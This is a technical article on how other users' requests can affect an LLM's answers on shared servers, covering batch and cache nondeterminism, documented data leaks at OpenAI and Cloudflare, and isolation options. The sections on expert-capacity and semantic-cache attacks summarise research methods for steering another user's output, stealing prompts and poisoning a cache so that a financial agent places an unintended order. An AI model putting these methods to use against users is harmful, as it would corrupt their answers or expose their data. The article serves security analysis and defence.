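Developers who want repeatable output set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The server then always picks the token with the highest score, so a rounding difference matters only if the top two are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case 280 steps into a reply. A score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens and changed the text that followed. That is the smallest step for a number of that size in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The reversal happened between repeated runs of a single request, so other users did not cause it, but a change in batch size can alter the scores in the same way.

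One different token can change everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier words when choosing the next one. In *LLM-42*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some pairs matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

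Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", so most of the variation came from later differences among the 992.

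*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such changes affect the substance of an answer. Two models received 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load: eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

| Result across the three loads | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
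| Accuracy | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

Load often changed the wording and sometimes the answer, but it made neither model noticeably better or worse on average. When a model is acting as an agent, a change in wording may change what it does. Qi and colleagues report that 2 of 188 requests to use a software tool produced a different command when the shape of the batch changed.

Ben would rarely notice this in an ordinary chat, since his answers would vary each time anyway. It matters more to an auditor trying to reproduce a decision. It also means that, even with the same random draws, an ordinary service can fail the replay test for noninterference on wording as well as timing.

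### Computation that gives the same result in any batch

A system is *batch-invariant* if a request gets exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. Simplifying the notation in *Detent*, this means that

F(x, s, B) = F(x, s, B′) for all B and B′

where x is Ben's prompt, s is the seed that fixes the random draws, and B and B′ are any two states of the rest of the server, including its other requests and its cache. This is noninterference for the words of the reply, though it doesn't cover their timing.

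The most direct method is to make the software add numbers in the same order at every batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with vLLM's normal settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvement. Gond and colleagues found that one customer's need for repeatable output could slow everyone down. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

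One system writes quickly and checks afterwards. It recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, and if one differs from the original, it discards the text from that token onward and continues from the last match. It checks only requests that need repeatable output, and more than half of those needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batch to a fixed shape while the model writes, so that the routines always process the same size. This avoids rewriting most of the routines but wastes computation on empty places in the batch when few people are using the server.

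*Detent* has since removed most of the slowdown. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines are already unaffected by the batch, and that the variation comes from the software switching between routines as the batch size changes. They fixed the relevant choices in advance for each expected pattern of traffic. Each output token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with normal settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, the model and the fixed choices stay the same, and an unexpected change in traffic can make the service much slower.

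### Prompt caching and an agent's course

A cache hit can also change the order of additions, because the server processes only the new part of the prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often this changes what an agent does. It used 80 tasks in which a model works through several turns with simulated software tools, making about ten requests per task. Requests ran at temperature zero and one at a time, so the batch could not vary.

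Patodiya ran every task twice with caching off in each of ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. None of the 800 repeats differed, even in the probability the model gave each token. Turning caching on changed the course of 36.2% of the tasks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 16-bit precision, and 75.0% when the weights were compressed to about four bits each, a common way to save memory. A later version of the experiment used ten random task orders and produced similar averages of 37.4% and 82.5%.

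Those figures come from the serving program llama.cpp. On vLLM, caching changed 62.5% of tasks for the Qwen model and 53.8% for a Llama model, both at 16-bit precision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that caching changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three families of models.

Patodiya found that compression increased the effect because caching disturbed the scores more, on average 4.9 times as much at three bits as at 16. Near-ties became only slightly more common. When Patodiya converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them through the 16-bit routines, the share of changed tasks fell to about a third. The main cause was therefore the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights, and other programs may behave differently.

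Caching did not measurably change average accuracy. In 1,300 comparisons on math problems, it turned 13 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent tasks were too hard for these small models, so the results don't show whether caching affected success on them.

Patodiya did not test a server with several users, so the claim that Ana could change Ben's answer in this way is an inference. The best support is that earlier tasks affected later ones. Depending on the number format, 12 to 20 of the 80 tasks differed from the uncached version in some orders but not in others. If the earlier tasks had been Ana's and the later ones Ben's, her use of the server would have changed his results.

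The inference holds only if the two users share a cache. On OpenAI's or Anthropic's own service, they would have to belong to the same organisation or use a gateway that groups its customers together. Anthropic says that caching doesn't change Claude's responses. Patodiya's results are for open-source servers, so they can't show whether that is exactly true.

### Why rounding is hard to steer

Ana affects Ben's rounding mainly because her requests add to the server's load. Gond and colleagues explain that the differences come from how the server performs the sums for Ben's own tokens, and that the numbers in other people's text do not enter into those sums. Someone could deliberately make a server busier, but to produce a chosen error they would have to know where two possible next tokens in Ben's reply were nearly tied and how a particular batch would round their scores. Other people's requests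 would also keep changing the batch.

Rounding is also unlikely to change a word that the model strongly prefers. Patodiya compared the gap between the top two scores with how often caching changed the token, for the Qwen model at four bits.

| Gap between the top two scores | Tokens changed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 22 of 90 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 of 629 |
| Above 3 | 0 of 8,038 |

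A gap of 3 means the first choice is about 20 times as likely as the second. Rounding might change "Queens" to "New York City", but it would be a poor way to make a model recommend a particular company.

Some servers that use 8-bit numbers are an exception. Xin and colleagues note that these servers can set a single scale for a whole batch, based on the values in it. A large value from Ana's text could then change how the server rounds Ben's numbers, so what she wrote would matter as well as her presence in the batch. Setting a separate scale for each token, or fixing the scale in advance, prevents this.

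### Competition for experts

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. Some of their layers contain several components called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, which saves computation. If every expert accepts all the tokens the router sends it, Ana's tokens do not affect where Ben's go. But some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take, so that no single expert holds up the batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

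capacity = C × k × N / n

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts each token uses, n the total number of experts and C the amount of slack. With 96 tokens, eight experts and two experts per token, the average load is 24 tokens per expert, and a C of 1.5 would allow 36. Once an expert is full, a further token must skip it or go to another. If Ana's tokens come first, they can take the place that one of Ben's would have had.

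The Google DeepMind researchers showed that somebody could exploit this. They asked a version of the open model Mixtral for the sum of 1 and 1, and changed its most likely answer from "2" to "1" by choosing the other seven requests in the batch. The same seven requests also made the model get one of two other sums wrong.

This was a proof of concept under favourable conditions. Mixtral is not normally vulnerable because it has no capacity limit, so the researchers added one. That limit was so tight that it would almost certainly have damaged longer replies. The researchers also controlled all the other requests in the batch and always put the target last. The model's output was uncertain even before the attack, with a probability of only 26% for "2". The attack failed when each expert could take at least half the tokens in the batch, or when they shuffled the requests.

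Competition for experts can also reveal another user's text. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a model in which the experts chose which tokens to accept from the whole batch. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a single common English word, from another user in the same batch. The experiment used only the first two layers of a modified Mixtral, and the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could repeatedly place requests beside the victim's. The result shows that this design can leak text, but it is weak evidence that anyone could read a stranger's prompt on a commercial service.

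Newer methods for speeding up these models make requests depend on each other in more ways. According to *XShare* (2026), a batch of 32 tokens can require 62% of all the experts in a layer, and a batch of 64 can require 95%. Loading so many from memory is slow, so *XShare* chooses experts for the batch as a whole. *BASE* (2026) limits how many experts the server loads for each batch, and *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) applies capacity limits while the model is in use. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) is more cautious because it guarantees each token its own top few experts before adding others that the batch is already using.

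With such methods, the content of other people's requests can affect which experts process Ben's text. Someone could therefore, in principle, write requests to steer that effect, though these papers propose ways to save time and don't show that anyone has done so. Batch-invariant arithmetic would not remove the dependence, because it only keeps rounding consistent. Xin and colleagues explicitly assume a model whose output for each request depends mathematically on that request alone. A deployer can meet this condition by removing capacity limits and choosing experts separately for each token, but the model will then run somewhat slower or use more memory.

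### Caches that return a stored answer

A *semantic cache* has a much more direct effect, because it can give Ben an answer that the model wrote for Ana. GPTCache, in which Song and colleagues found a privacy leak, is one example. The software converts each question into an embedding and returns a stored answer if

similarity(new question, stored question) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. If nothing is similar enough, the model writes a new answer and the cache stores it.

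Suppose Ana asks how much notice a landlord must give in Scotland, and Ben then asks the same about England. The questions differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close enough for Ben to get Ana's answer about Scotland. Neither has done anything wrong, and Ben may not be able to tell from the reply that it was written for someone else.

Raising τ prevents some of these errors but makes the cache less useful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, put a lower limit on the share of reused answers that are wrong:

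share of reused answers that are wrong ≥ 1 − r / h

Here h is the share of questions that the cache answers, and r is the share for which the stored answer would be right. If h is 40% and r is only 30%, at least a quarter of the cache's answers must be wrong. An operator that keeps loosening the matching to save more money will eventually push h above r.

Someone can also plant a wrong answer on purpose. Zhang and colleagues stored malicious answers under questions that the cache treated as similar to the victim's, even though they had different meanings. The attack had a hit rate of 86% against a model's responses and 90.6% against an agent's use of tools. The agent's accuracy in using tools also fell substantially. In a case study, a financial agent placed an order that its user had not intended. The attacker did not need access to the cache's contents or to the model that computed the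 embeddings.

Unlike rounding, semantic caching lets an attacker choose both which question to target and what answer the victim gets. Zhang and colleagues list Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft among the companies that have adopted it. As with prompt caches, giving each user a separate cache would protect them from strangers but save less. Turning the cache off removes the risk, as *LaCache* (2026) points out, but loses all the savings.

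### The cache-collision flaw in vLLM

A flaw in vLLM meant that its prompt cache could treat two different texts as the same. In a collision, two cached blocks have the same hash, or fingerprint, and the server may load keys and values computed from the wrong text. Ben's reply would then depend partly on text that was never in his prompt.

Collisions should be extremely rare. The advisory on the flaw, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages. At that rate, a service with 400 million requests a day, the volume Cursor reports for Tab, would have an accidental collision about every seven years.

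An attacker who knew which prompts other people were using could in theory deliberately write a text that collided with one of them. The risk arose because vLLM relied on a hash function built into the programming language Python, and a change in Python 3.12 made part of the function's output predictable, according to *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

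According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183*, the public record of the flaw, version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed it, and an assessment from February 2025 lists exploitation as "none". OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10, with a low impact on the integrity of results and none on confidentiality. The flaw is therefore a possible route for influence, separate from the faults that have put one customer's text in another's answer.

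Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes a related flaw in how vLLM hashed images. The hashes did not distinguish some images well enough, which could let an attacker poison the cache and cause inconsistent or unexpected output. The remedy for both flaws is a hash that reliably separates different inputs. This would not work for a semantic cache, which saves money by treating different questions as the same.

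## Faults that showed one user's data to another

Ordinary software faults have also shown users other people's data, without anyone attacking the service. In these leaks, a server reused a connection or a piece of memory that still held data from an earlier request.

Some reports of such leaks are much better supported than others. An incident counts as confirmed if the operator has acknowledged it, as independently reproduced if someone outside the company has recreated the fault under controlled conditions, and as alleged if neither has happened.

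### The ChatGPT fault of 20 March 2023

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI confirmed the fault the same week and explained how it had happened. The bug was in the software around the language model, not in the model itself.

When a user opens ChatGPT, the server looks up information about them, such as their list of conversations. OpenAI kept copies of this information in Redis, a fast data store, so that the server didn't have to query the main database every time. The server kept a pool of open connections to Redis. For each request, it took a connection from the pool, collected the reply and returned the connection, which another user's request could then use.

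Each connection behaved like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. The server matched replies to requests by order, so it treated the next reply in the queue as the answer to the request it had just sent. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, that reply stayed in the connection.

| Step | What the server does | Replies left in the connection |
|---|---|---|
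| 1 | Asks for Ana's details | None yet |
| 2 | Cancels Ana's request and returns the connection to the pool | Ana's details, once they arrive |
| 3 | Asks for Ben's details on the same connection | Ana's details, then Ben's |
| 4 | Takes the first reply and shows it to Ben | Ben's details |

In most cases the mix-up caused an error, and the user had to try again. Ben saw Ana's data only if it was the type he had requested. For example, he could see her list of chat titles if he had requested his own list, but not if he had requested his billing address.

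The number of wrong replies was therefore roughly

N × c × m

where N is the number of lookups, c the share that the server cancelled at the wrong moment and m the share of leftover replies that matched the next request's type. Take some invented numbers: with 10 million lookups, a c of 1 in 10,000 and an m of 1 in 20, there would be 50 wrong replies. If c rose tenfold, there would be 500. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that unintentionally caused a spike in cancellations, and a rare fault became a noticeable one. OpenAI could not rule out that payment details had been visible before that day, but it confirmed no such case.

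The most serious exposure involved payment details. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who opened their subscription management page might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and card type, expiry date and last four digits. Some confirmation emails showing the card type and last four digits also went to the wrong people. Full card numbers never appeared. The first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in another user's history if both users were active around the same time.

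OpenAI estimated that the bug may have made payment details visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. This is an upper estimate, because data leaked only if another person opened a misdirected email or the subscription page. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data somebody actually saw was extremely low.

OpenAI sent a patch to the maintainers of redis-py, the open-source library that contained the bug. It also added checks that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. These checks should also catch mix-ups with other causes. OpenAI compared several sources of data to identify users whose details the bug might have exposed, and notified them. It restored the service, and later all but a few hours of the chat histories.

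### The Cloudflare fault of August and September 2026

In 2026 a fault in Workers AI, Cloudflare's service that runs open models for developers, put some customers' text into answers that Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 gave to other customers. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, confirms the leak and attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the program that served the model. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes Cloudflare's report at length, reports that the leak affected 155 responses between 27 August and 9 September.

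Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* explains how the company splits the work of answering a prompt between servers. One server reads the prompt and computes its KV cache, which is called prefill. Another receives the cache and writes the reply, which is called decoding. Cloudflare can then tune each server for its own job and add capacity for long prompts or long answers separately. But the cache has to be sent from one server to the other, and the second server needs information about how much of it will arrive.

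Customers could send GLM-5.3 up to 1,048,576 tokens of context, but the cache on the prefill servers could hold only 681,280, about 65% of that. A prompt of 700,000 tokens was therefore permitted but too long for the cache. Cloudflare knew about this before the launch. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, the company assumed that SGLang would reject such a prompt with an error. An error would have inconvenienced a few customers but would not have leaked any data.

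SGLang did mark the prompts as rejected, but the rejection didn't stop them.

| Stage | What Cloudflare expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length check | SGLang rejects the prompt | SGLang marked it as rejected and put a one-token placeholder in its place |
| Prefill | Nothing | The first server filled one block of the cache |
| Handover | Nothing | A later check tested whether the request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, and let it through |
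| Decoding | Nothing | The second server read every block it had reserved for the long prompt |
| Reply | An error message | A success code and a fluent answer |

The reserved blocks still held material from earlier requests. Serving programs normally don't erase cache blocks between users, because it is faster just to write over them. This is safe as long as

blocks read for a request ⊆ blocks written for that request

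so that the new user's data has replaced everything the model will read. Suppose that Ben sends a document of 700,000 tokens and that each block holds 32 tokens. The second server reserves 21,875 blocks for him. The first server fills one of them, and the other 21,874 contain whatever previous requests left behind.

A model uses leftover keys and values the same way regardless of whose prompt they came from, so it could repeat a stranger's words or answer a stranger's question. Ben's document would have had almost no effect on the reply, because the placeholder had replaced it. The fault therefore let other customers' requests determine what the model wrote for him, and the reply revealed some of what those requests contained.

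Cloudflare's tests before the launch covered status codes, streaming and speed, but not whether the answers were correct. A leaking response passed all of them. Customers received no error message either, according to *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026). If testers had asked the model for a known fact placed in a 700,000-token document, the wrong answer would probably have exposed the problem before any customer used the model.

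Cloudflare had done other work on isolation. In early August, its *Smaller, faster, safer* described protecting the cache that requests share, which was necessary because the company was compressing models and caches to fit more requests onto the same hardware. The weakness was a known mismatch whose consequences nobody had tested.

Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC. By 19:40 it had corrected the configuration, installed a patched version of SGLang and made the model public again.

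Customers learned little of this at the time. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), a copy of that day's status notice, mentions only "increased errors" with GLM-5.3, not that the model had been disclosing data for almost two weeks. Cloudflare published the full explanation 47 days later, on the same day as a post by the SGLang team. Both Digital Matters and Cornelißen point out that the report doesn't say whether Cloudflare contacted the customers involved.

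A single response could draw on blocks from several earlier requests, so the count of 155 responses does not show how many people's text appeared in them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the fault, and the affected requests looked like normal work with long documents.

### The repair, and related faults in SGLang

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the longest permitted prompt. The patched SGLang rejects overlong requests before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare also now compares the cache size with the permitted context before it deploys a model. This check may matter more than the extra memory, because the available space can shrink again. Cornelißen advises anyone running SGLang to repeat the comparison after every change to the weights, their compression or how the model is divided among processors.

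Another SGLang user had already reported the bug on 6 July, more than seven weeks before Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3, saying that it could make a model produce garbage. Nobody treated this as a privacy problem, probably because the data left in memory on a single-user test server all belongs to that user, and a reply based on it just looks like nonsense. On a shared server, the same bug may put text from another user's document in the reply.

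The SGLang team also described a family of related faults, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". Suppose Ana cancels a long request while the first server is still sending her cache to the second. The second server releases her blocks and assigns them to Ben. The rest of Ana's data then arrives and is written to Ben's blocks.

Erasing memory between users would not prevent this leak, as it would have prevented Cloudflare's, because Ana's data arrives after the erasure. The second server has to reject late data, or the software has to keep Ana's blocks out of use until the transfer has definitely stopped. SGLang can also have the second server check that the cache it received matches the one the first server sent, by comparing checksums (short fingerprints of the data). This check is off by default because it slows the service and doesn't yet cover every type of model.

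From early 2025 onwards, these faults affected standard configurations of installations that separate prefill from decoding and use one of three common transfer systems. A single server that does both jobs is not affected. SGLang's October releases fixed most of the problems, though some corrections were due only in the following version, and older branches will not receive them. The team has confirmed the flaw, but Cornelißen mentions no case in which late data exposed a real customer's text.

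The bug at OpenAI and both kinds of bug in SGLang involved requests that ended early, probably because faults in the code that cleans up after such requests are harder to notice. A busy service completes millions of requests a day, so a fault in the code that handles them soon becomes obvious. The cleanup code for cancelled or rejected requests runs much less often, and tests with ordinary traffic may hardly touch it. A replay test for noninterference would therefore need to include cancelled, rejected and oversized requests.

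### Why a screenshot proves little

OpenAI and Cloudflare could find out what had happened because they could examine their own servers, whereas a user who suspects a leak may have only a screenshot of an answer that seems meant for somebody else.

A genuine screenshot of what looks like another user's data may not show a leak. A language model can invent a convincing email from a fictional claims manager at a real insurance firm, or repeat a passage it memorised in training. The text may also come from the user's own account, such as a forgotten chat, a connected inbox or a colleague's file in a shared project. If an app or gateway between the user and the provider has swapped two replies, other people's data has leaked, but the provider's servers may have worked correctly. Some systems show real text from other people without any serving fault. The chatbot Lee Luda, for example, selected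 its replies from a database of private messages.

Probability theory gives a way to weigh such an image. For the two simplest explanations, a leak and an invention,

odds of a leak after seeing the image = odds before × Pr(image | leak) / Pr(image | invention)

If an invented email looks just like a leaked one, the final fraction is 1 and the image doesn't change the odds. Suppose a service writes 100 million answers a day, of which 100 contain an invented message that looks private and one contains a real message from another user. A screenshot of such a message would then have about a 1% chance of showing a leak. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a service with very few leaks could still produce many alarming screenshots.

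Testers can distinguish a leak from an invention by using text that a model could not have guessed. For example, one of two cooperating testers with separate accounts could send a random code of ten letters and digits. There are 36¹⁰ possible codes, or about 3.7 million billion, so if the same code appeared in the other account, invention would not be a credible explanation. Even one match would show that data had leaked between the accounts. The testers could then repeat the experiment with a direct connection to the provider to find out whether a gateway was responsible. Gu and colleagues used random text for a similar reason when they tested whether accounts shared a prompt cache, as did Fahey.

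Planned tests can easily miss a fault that lasts nine hours or affects 155 answers, so investigators depend on records afterwards. The best evidence would come from the person whose text appeared, if they could show that they had sent those words to the same service shortly before and had not published them anywhere. If they sent them after the model's training data was collected, that also rules out memorisation. The recipient would need to supply the exact request and response, the time, and the provider's identifier for the response. With these, the operator can look up which server handled the request and what else was in its memory.

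Few users keep such records, so *AI API security* (2026), a guide from the web-security company cside, recommends that businesses log information about each request and response. Without these logs, businesses can't tell a model's mistake from an answer meant for another user.

### A well-documented allegation

A developer's post on Google's AI forum, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, shows how much one user can learn about a fault without access to Google's systems. The developer used Gemini models to write investment profiles. One request gathered research on a company into a dossier, and a second turned the dossier into a profile with 24 fields.

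Two runs on the same preferred stock, 1 hour and 50 minutes apart, produced profiles in which 20 of the 24 fields matched exactly, even though the dossiers were different. The first dossier listed the stock's price as $14.23 and the second as $14.26, but the second profile gave it as $14.23. The developer searched the text of the second request as sent and found none of the first dossier's figures.

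Chance can't explain this, because even a model with a 95% probability of repeating each token would reproduce 500 tokens in a row less than once in 100 billion attempts. The old text must have been stored somewhere or reached the model by a route the developer missed.

It is much less clear where that was. The responses had different identifiers, and Google's usage records showed separate work for each. The prompts had 11,897 and 15,067 tokens, and the models used 6,855 and 4,982 tokens for reasoning. Neither response listed any prompt cache use, and a working prompt cache could not have caused the problem because the old price was not in the new prompt.

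The developer also ruled out caching in the program that sent the requests and in LiteLLM, the gateway software it used. In tests on a second stock, duplicates appeared irregularly. Profiles written 44 minutes apart were duplicates, profiles written 26 minutes apart were not, and one profile matched another from three days earlier. A third company's profiles, written in between, were correct each time.

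The developer made the logs available for others to check, which makes this far better evidence than a screenshot. It is still only an allegation, because the logs come from one person's computer, and the developer is asking Google to investigate in a post that contains no confirmation from the company. More importantly, the returned text came from the developer's own earlier request, so even if Google's servers were at fault, the post gives no evidence that anything passed from one customer to another.

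The same post mentions an earlier forum thread in which a user claimed that Google's Vertex service leaked text between requests that used a stored context and images. A Google engineer tried to reproduce the fault and could not. This makes the claim less likely to be true but doesn't refute it, since a fault that depends on timing or load may not appear in every test.

| Report | Grade | Best public evidence | Main uncertainty |
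|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Confirmed by the operator | OpenAI's explanation of the bug | How many people saw another user's details |
| GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, August to September 2026 | Confirmed by the operator | Cloudflare's report, after its engineers had reproduced the leak | How many customers' text appeared in the 155 responses |
| Repeated investment profiles from Gemini | Only alleged | One developer's logs | Whether the fault was Google's, and whether it could cross accounts |
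| Text leaking between requests on Vertex | Only alleged | A forum thread | Whether the fault existed |

Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of any of these faults. The July report of the SGLang bug comes closest, because another user had encountered the fault that caused Cloudflare's leak, though not the leak itself.

There have probably been more leaks of this kind than the confirmed cases. Cloudflare's fault ran for almost two weeks before an outside researcher reported it, and its first public signs were garbage output in one place and increased errors in another. Someone who gets a few odd paragraphs from a chatbot will usually assume the model made a mistake and ask again. They are right in most cases, so the rare leak is hard to notice.

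## What isolation a deployer can and cannot promise

A deployer can promise to limit what it does with a customer's data and how much of the service the customer shares with others, but it can't promise that its software has no unknown faults. These promises range in strength from a contract clause to hardware that attests which software it is running. A stronger promise is harder to break, but it doesn't necessarily cover more channels. For example, a bank could buy the strongest protection available and still get a model that has become more flattering because of other users' ratings.

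### A contract not to train

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default, at no extra charge. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. If it keeps that promise, the bank's documents never affect the weights, so no future version of Claude can repeat them to a competitor.

The contract stops the bank from influencing other users' answers through training, but those users can still influence the bank's answers. The bank's staff normally use the same weights as everyone else, and the laboratory may have trained those weights on the chats and ratings of consumers who allowed it. The contract also has no effect on caches, batches or serving faults, which involve requests the service is currently handling.

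A customer can hardly verify the promise, since the leading laboratories don't publish their training data. OpenAI tells businesses that independent auditors validate its testing and monitoring. Unlike a customer, an auditor can examine the controls that are supposed to keep business data out of training. The bank could also put a random code in its prompts and see whether later models complete it. If one did, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but the bank would learn little if none did, because models rarely memorise something they have seen once.

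### Keeping data for less time

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Under *zero data retention*, a provider agrees not to store prompts and responses once it has answered. Customers need the provider's approval for this arrangement, and it has exceptions at both companies.

| What can remain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Encrypted, on the machine's local storage, for up to 24 hours | In memory until the cache expires |
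| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Any flagged inputs and outputs, for up to 2 years |
| Features that need storage | Files, batch jobs, stored conversations and others | Files, batch jobs, code execution and others |
| The most capable models | OpenAI can make a model ineligible after written notice | Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require 30 days, with some exceptions |

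Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request separately and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's staff can't read the retained text by default. A small group of reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

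Many banks and hospitals couldn't accept this. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic then announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both systems, the customer stores its recent prompts and responses in its own cloud account, and the provider's automated systems search them for signs of misuse. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), while Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer's own security team.

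Anthropic doesn't charge for this arrangement, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. The customer also can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's batch service or run Anthropic's hosted agents.

Short retention mainly prevents later harm. Once text is deleted, nobody can steal it, show it to the wrong person in a chat history, or train on it after a policy change. Short retention does much less to prevent leaks from requests in progress. The fault at Cloudflare exposed leftover KV cache, which a provider could have held in memory under either company's zero-retention terms. Zero retention can also make a leak harder to investigate, because the operator has no stored prompts to compare with a suspicious answer. A business that chooses it therefore has more reason to keep its own logs.

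The customer can't watch the provider delete anything. Keeping the stored copy in the customer's own account is better, because the customer can then see who opens it and withdraw access. But this doesn't show whether another copy exists.

### Separate stores and caches

Giving each customer a separate memory store and prompt cache prevents one customer's notes and cached text from reaching another's requests. Some products separate more. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each of the company's personal agents, called dots, has its own computer. None of these measures affects the shared weights or the other requests in a batch.

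The main drawback of isolation is that customers can't reuse each other's notes or cached text. An app developer can recover some of the benefit of caching without the provider's help. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends starting each prompt with the standing instructions, followed by a hard-to-guess identifier for the user, then any retrieved documents and the user's own words. All users can then share the cache for the instructions, but nobody can match another user's text beyond the identifier.

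The order matters because apps often add private material automatically. In NVIDIA's example, a travel app puts the current date after the user's question. An attacker who tries the same question with different dates may learn from a fast reply when someone else asked it.

Customers can test this promise better than they can test most others. A tester with two accounts can send the same random text from each and look for cache hits, as Gu and colleagues did, or save a made-up fact in one account's memory and ask about it from the other. Finding nothing doesn't rule out a leak by another route. Operators can also monitor continuously, and AWS recommends an alarm that goes off when an agent tries to read another customer's area or writes to memory unusually often.

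### Dedicated hardware

A customer can go further and pay for machines that process nobody else's requests. Other customers then can't share its cache, change the size of its batches or compete with it for experts. Dedicated machines also make some unknown faults less harmful. If a server reads memory left over from an earlier request, as Cloudflare's did, the leftover data belongs to the same customer, though people within the customer's company could still see each other's text.

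Faults in other parts of the service can still expose one customer's data to another. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 came from the software that looked up account details, not from the machines that ran the model. To prevent this kind of leak, a deployer would also have to duplicate its databases, login system and billing pages for each customer.

Dedicated hardware is expensive because servers are efficient only when they are busy. Suppose that a server can process 64 requests at once and that the bank averages eight at a time. The bank would pay for roughly an eighth of the machine on a shared service but for all of it on dedicated hardware, so each answer would cost about eight times as much. A customer with steady, heavy traffic would pay a much smaller premium.

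Some offers sound like dedicated hardware but aren't. OpenAI charges 10% more to process requests for its newer models in a chosen region, which determines what continent the machine is on but not who else is using it. Reserved capacity may guarantee a certain speed on machines that other customers share. Unless a customer runs an open model on its own computers, it usually has to rely on the contract to tell whether its hardware is dedicated.

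### Confidential computing

Dedicated hardware keeps strangers off Ana's machine, but the machine's operator can still read her text. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The processor runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose contents neither the rest of the machine nor an administrator can read.

Ana also needs evidence that such an environment exists and contains the right software. This is called *attestation*. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each chip during manufacture, and no software can read it. Before the server receives anything secret, the graphics processor and the main processor produce signed reports of their state. A verification service checks them and, in simplified form, approves the server only if

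signature is valid, and fingerprint of the running software = expected fingerprint

The server then receives its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), from Google, describes software that also lets a user's app encrypt each prompt so that only the approved server can read it. Google lets customers of one of its confidential services have Intel check the evidence, so they don't have to rely on Google to vouch for its own machines.

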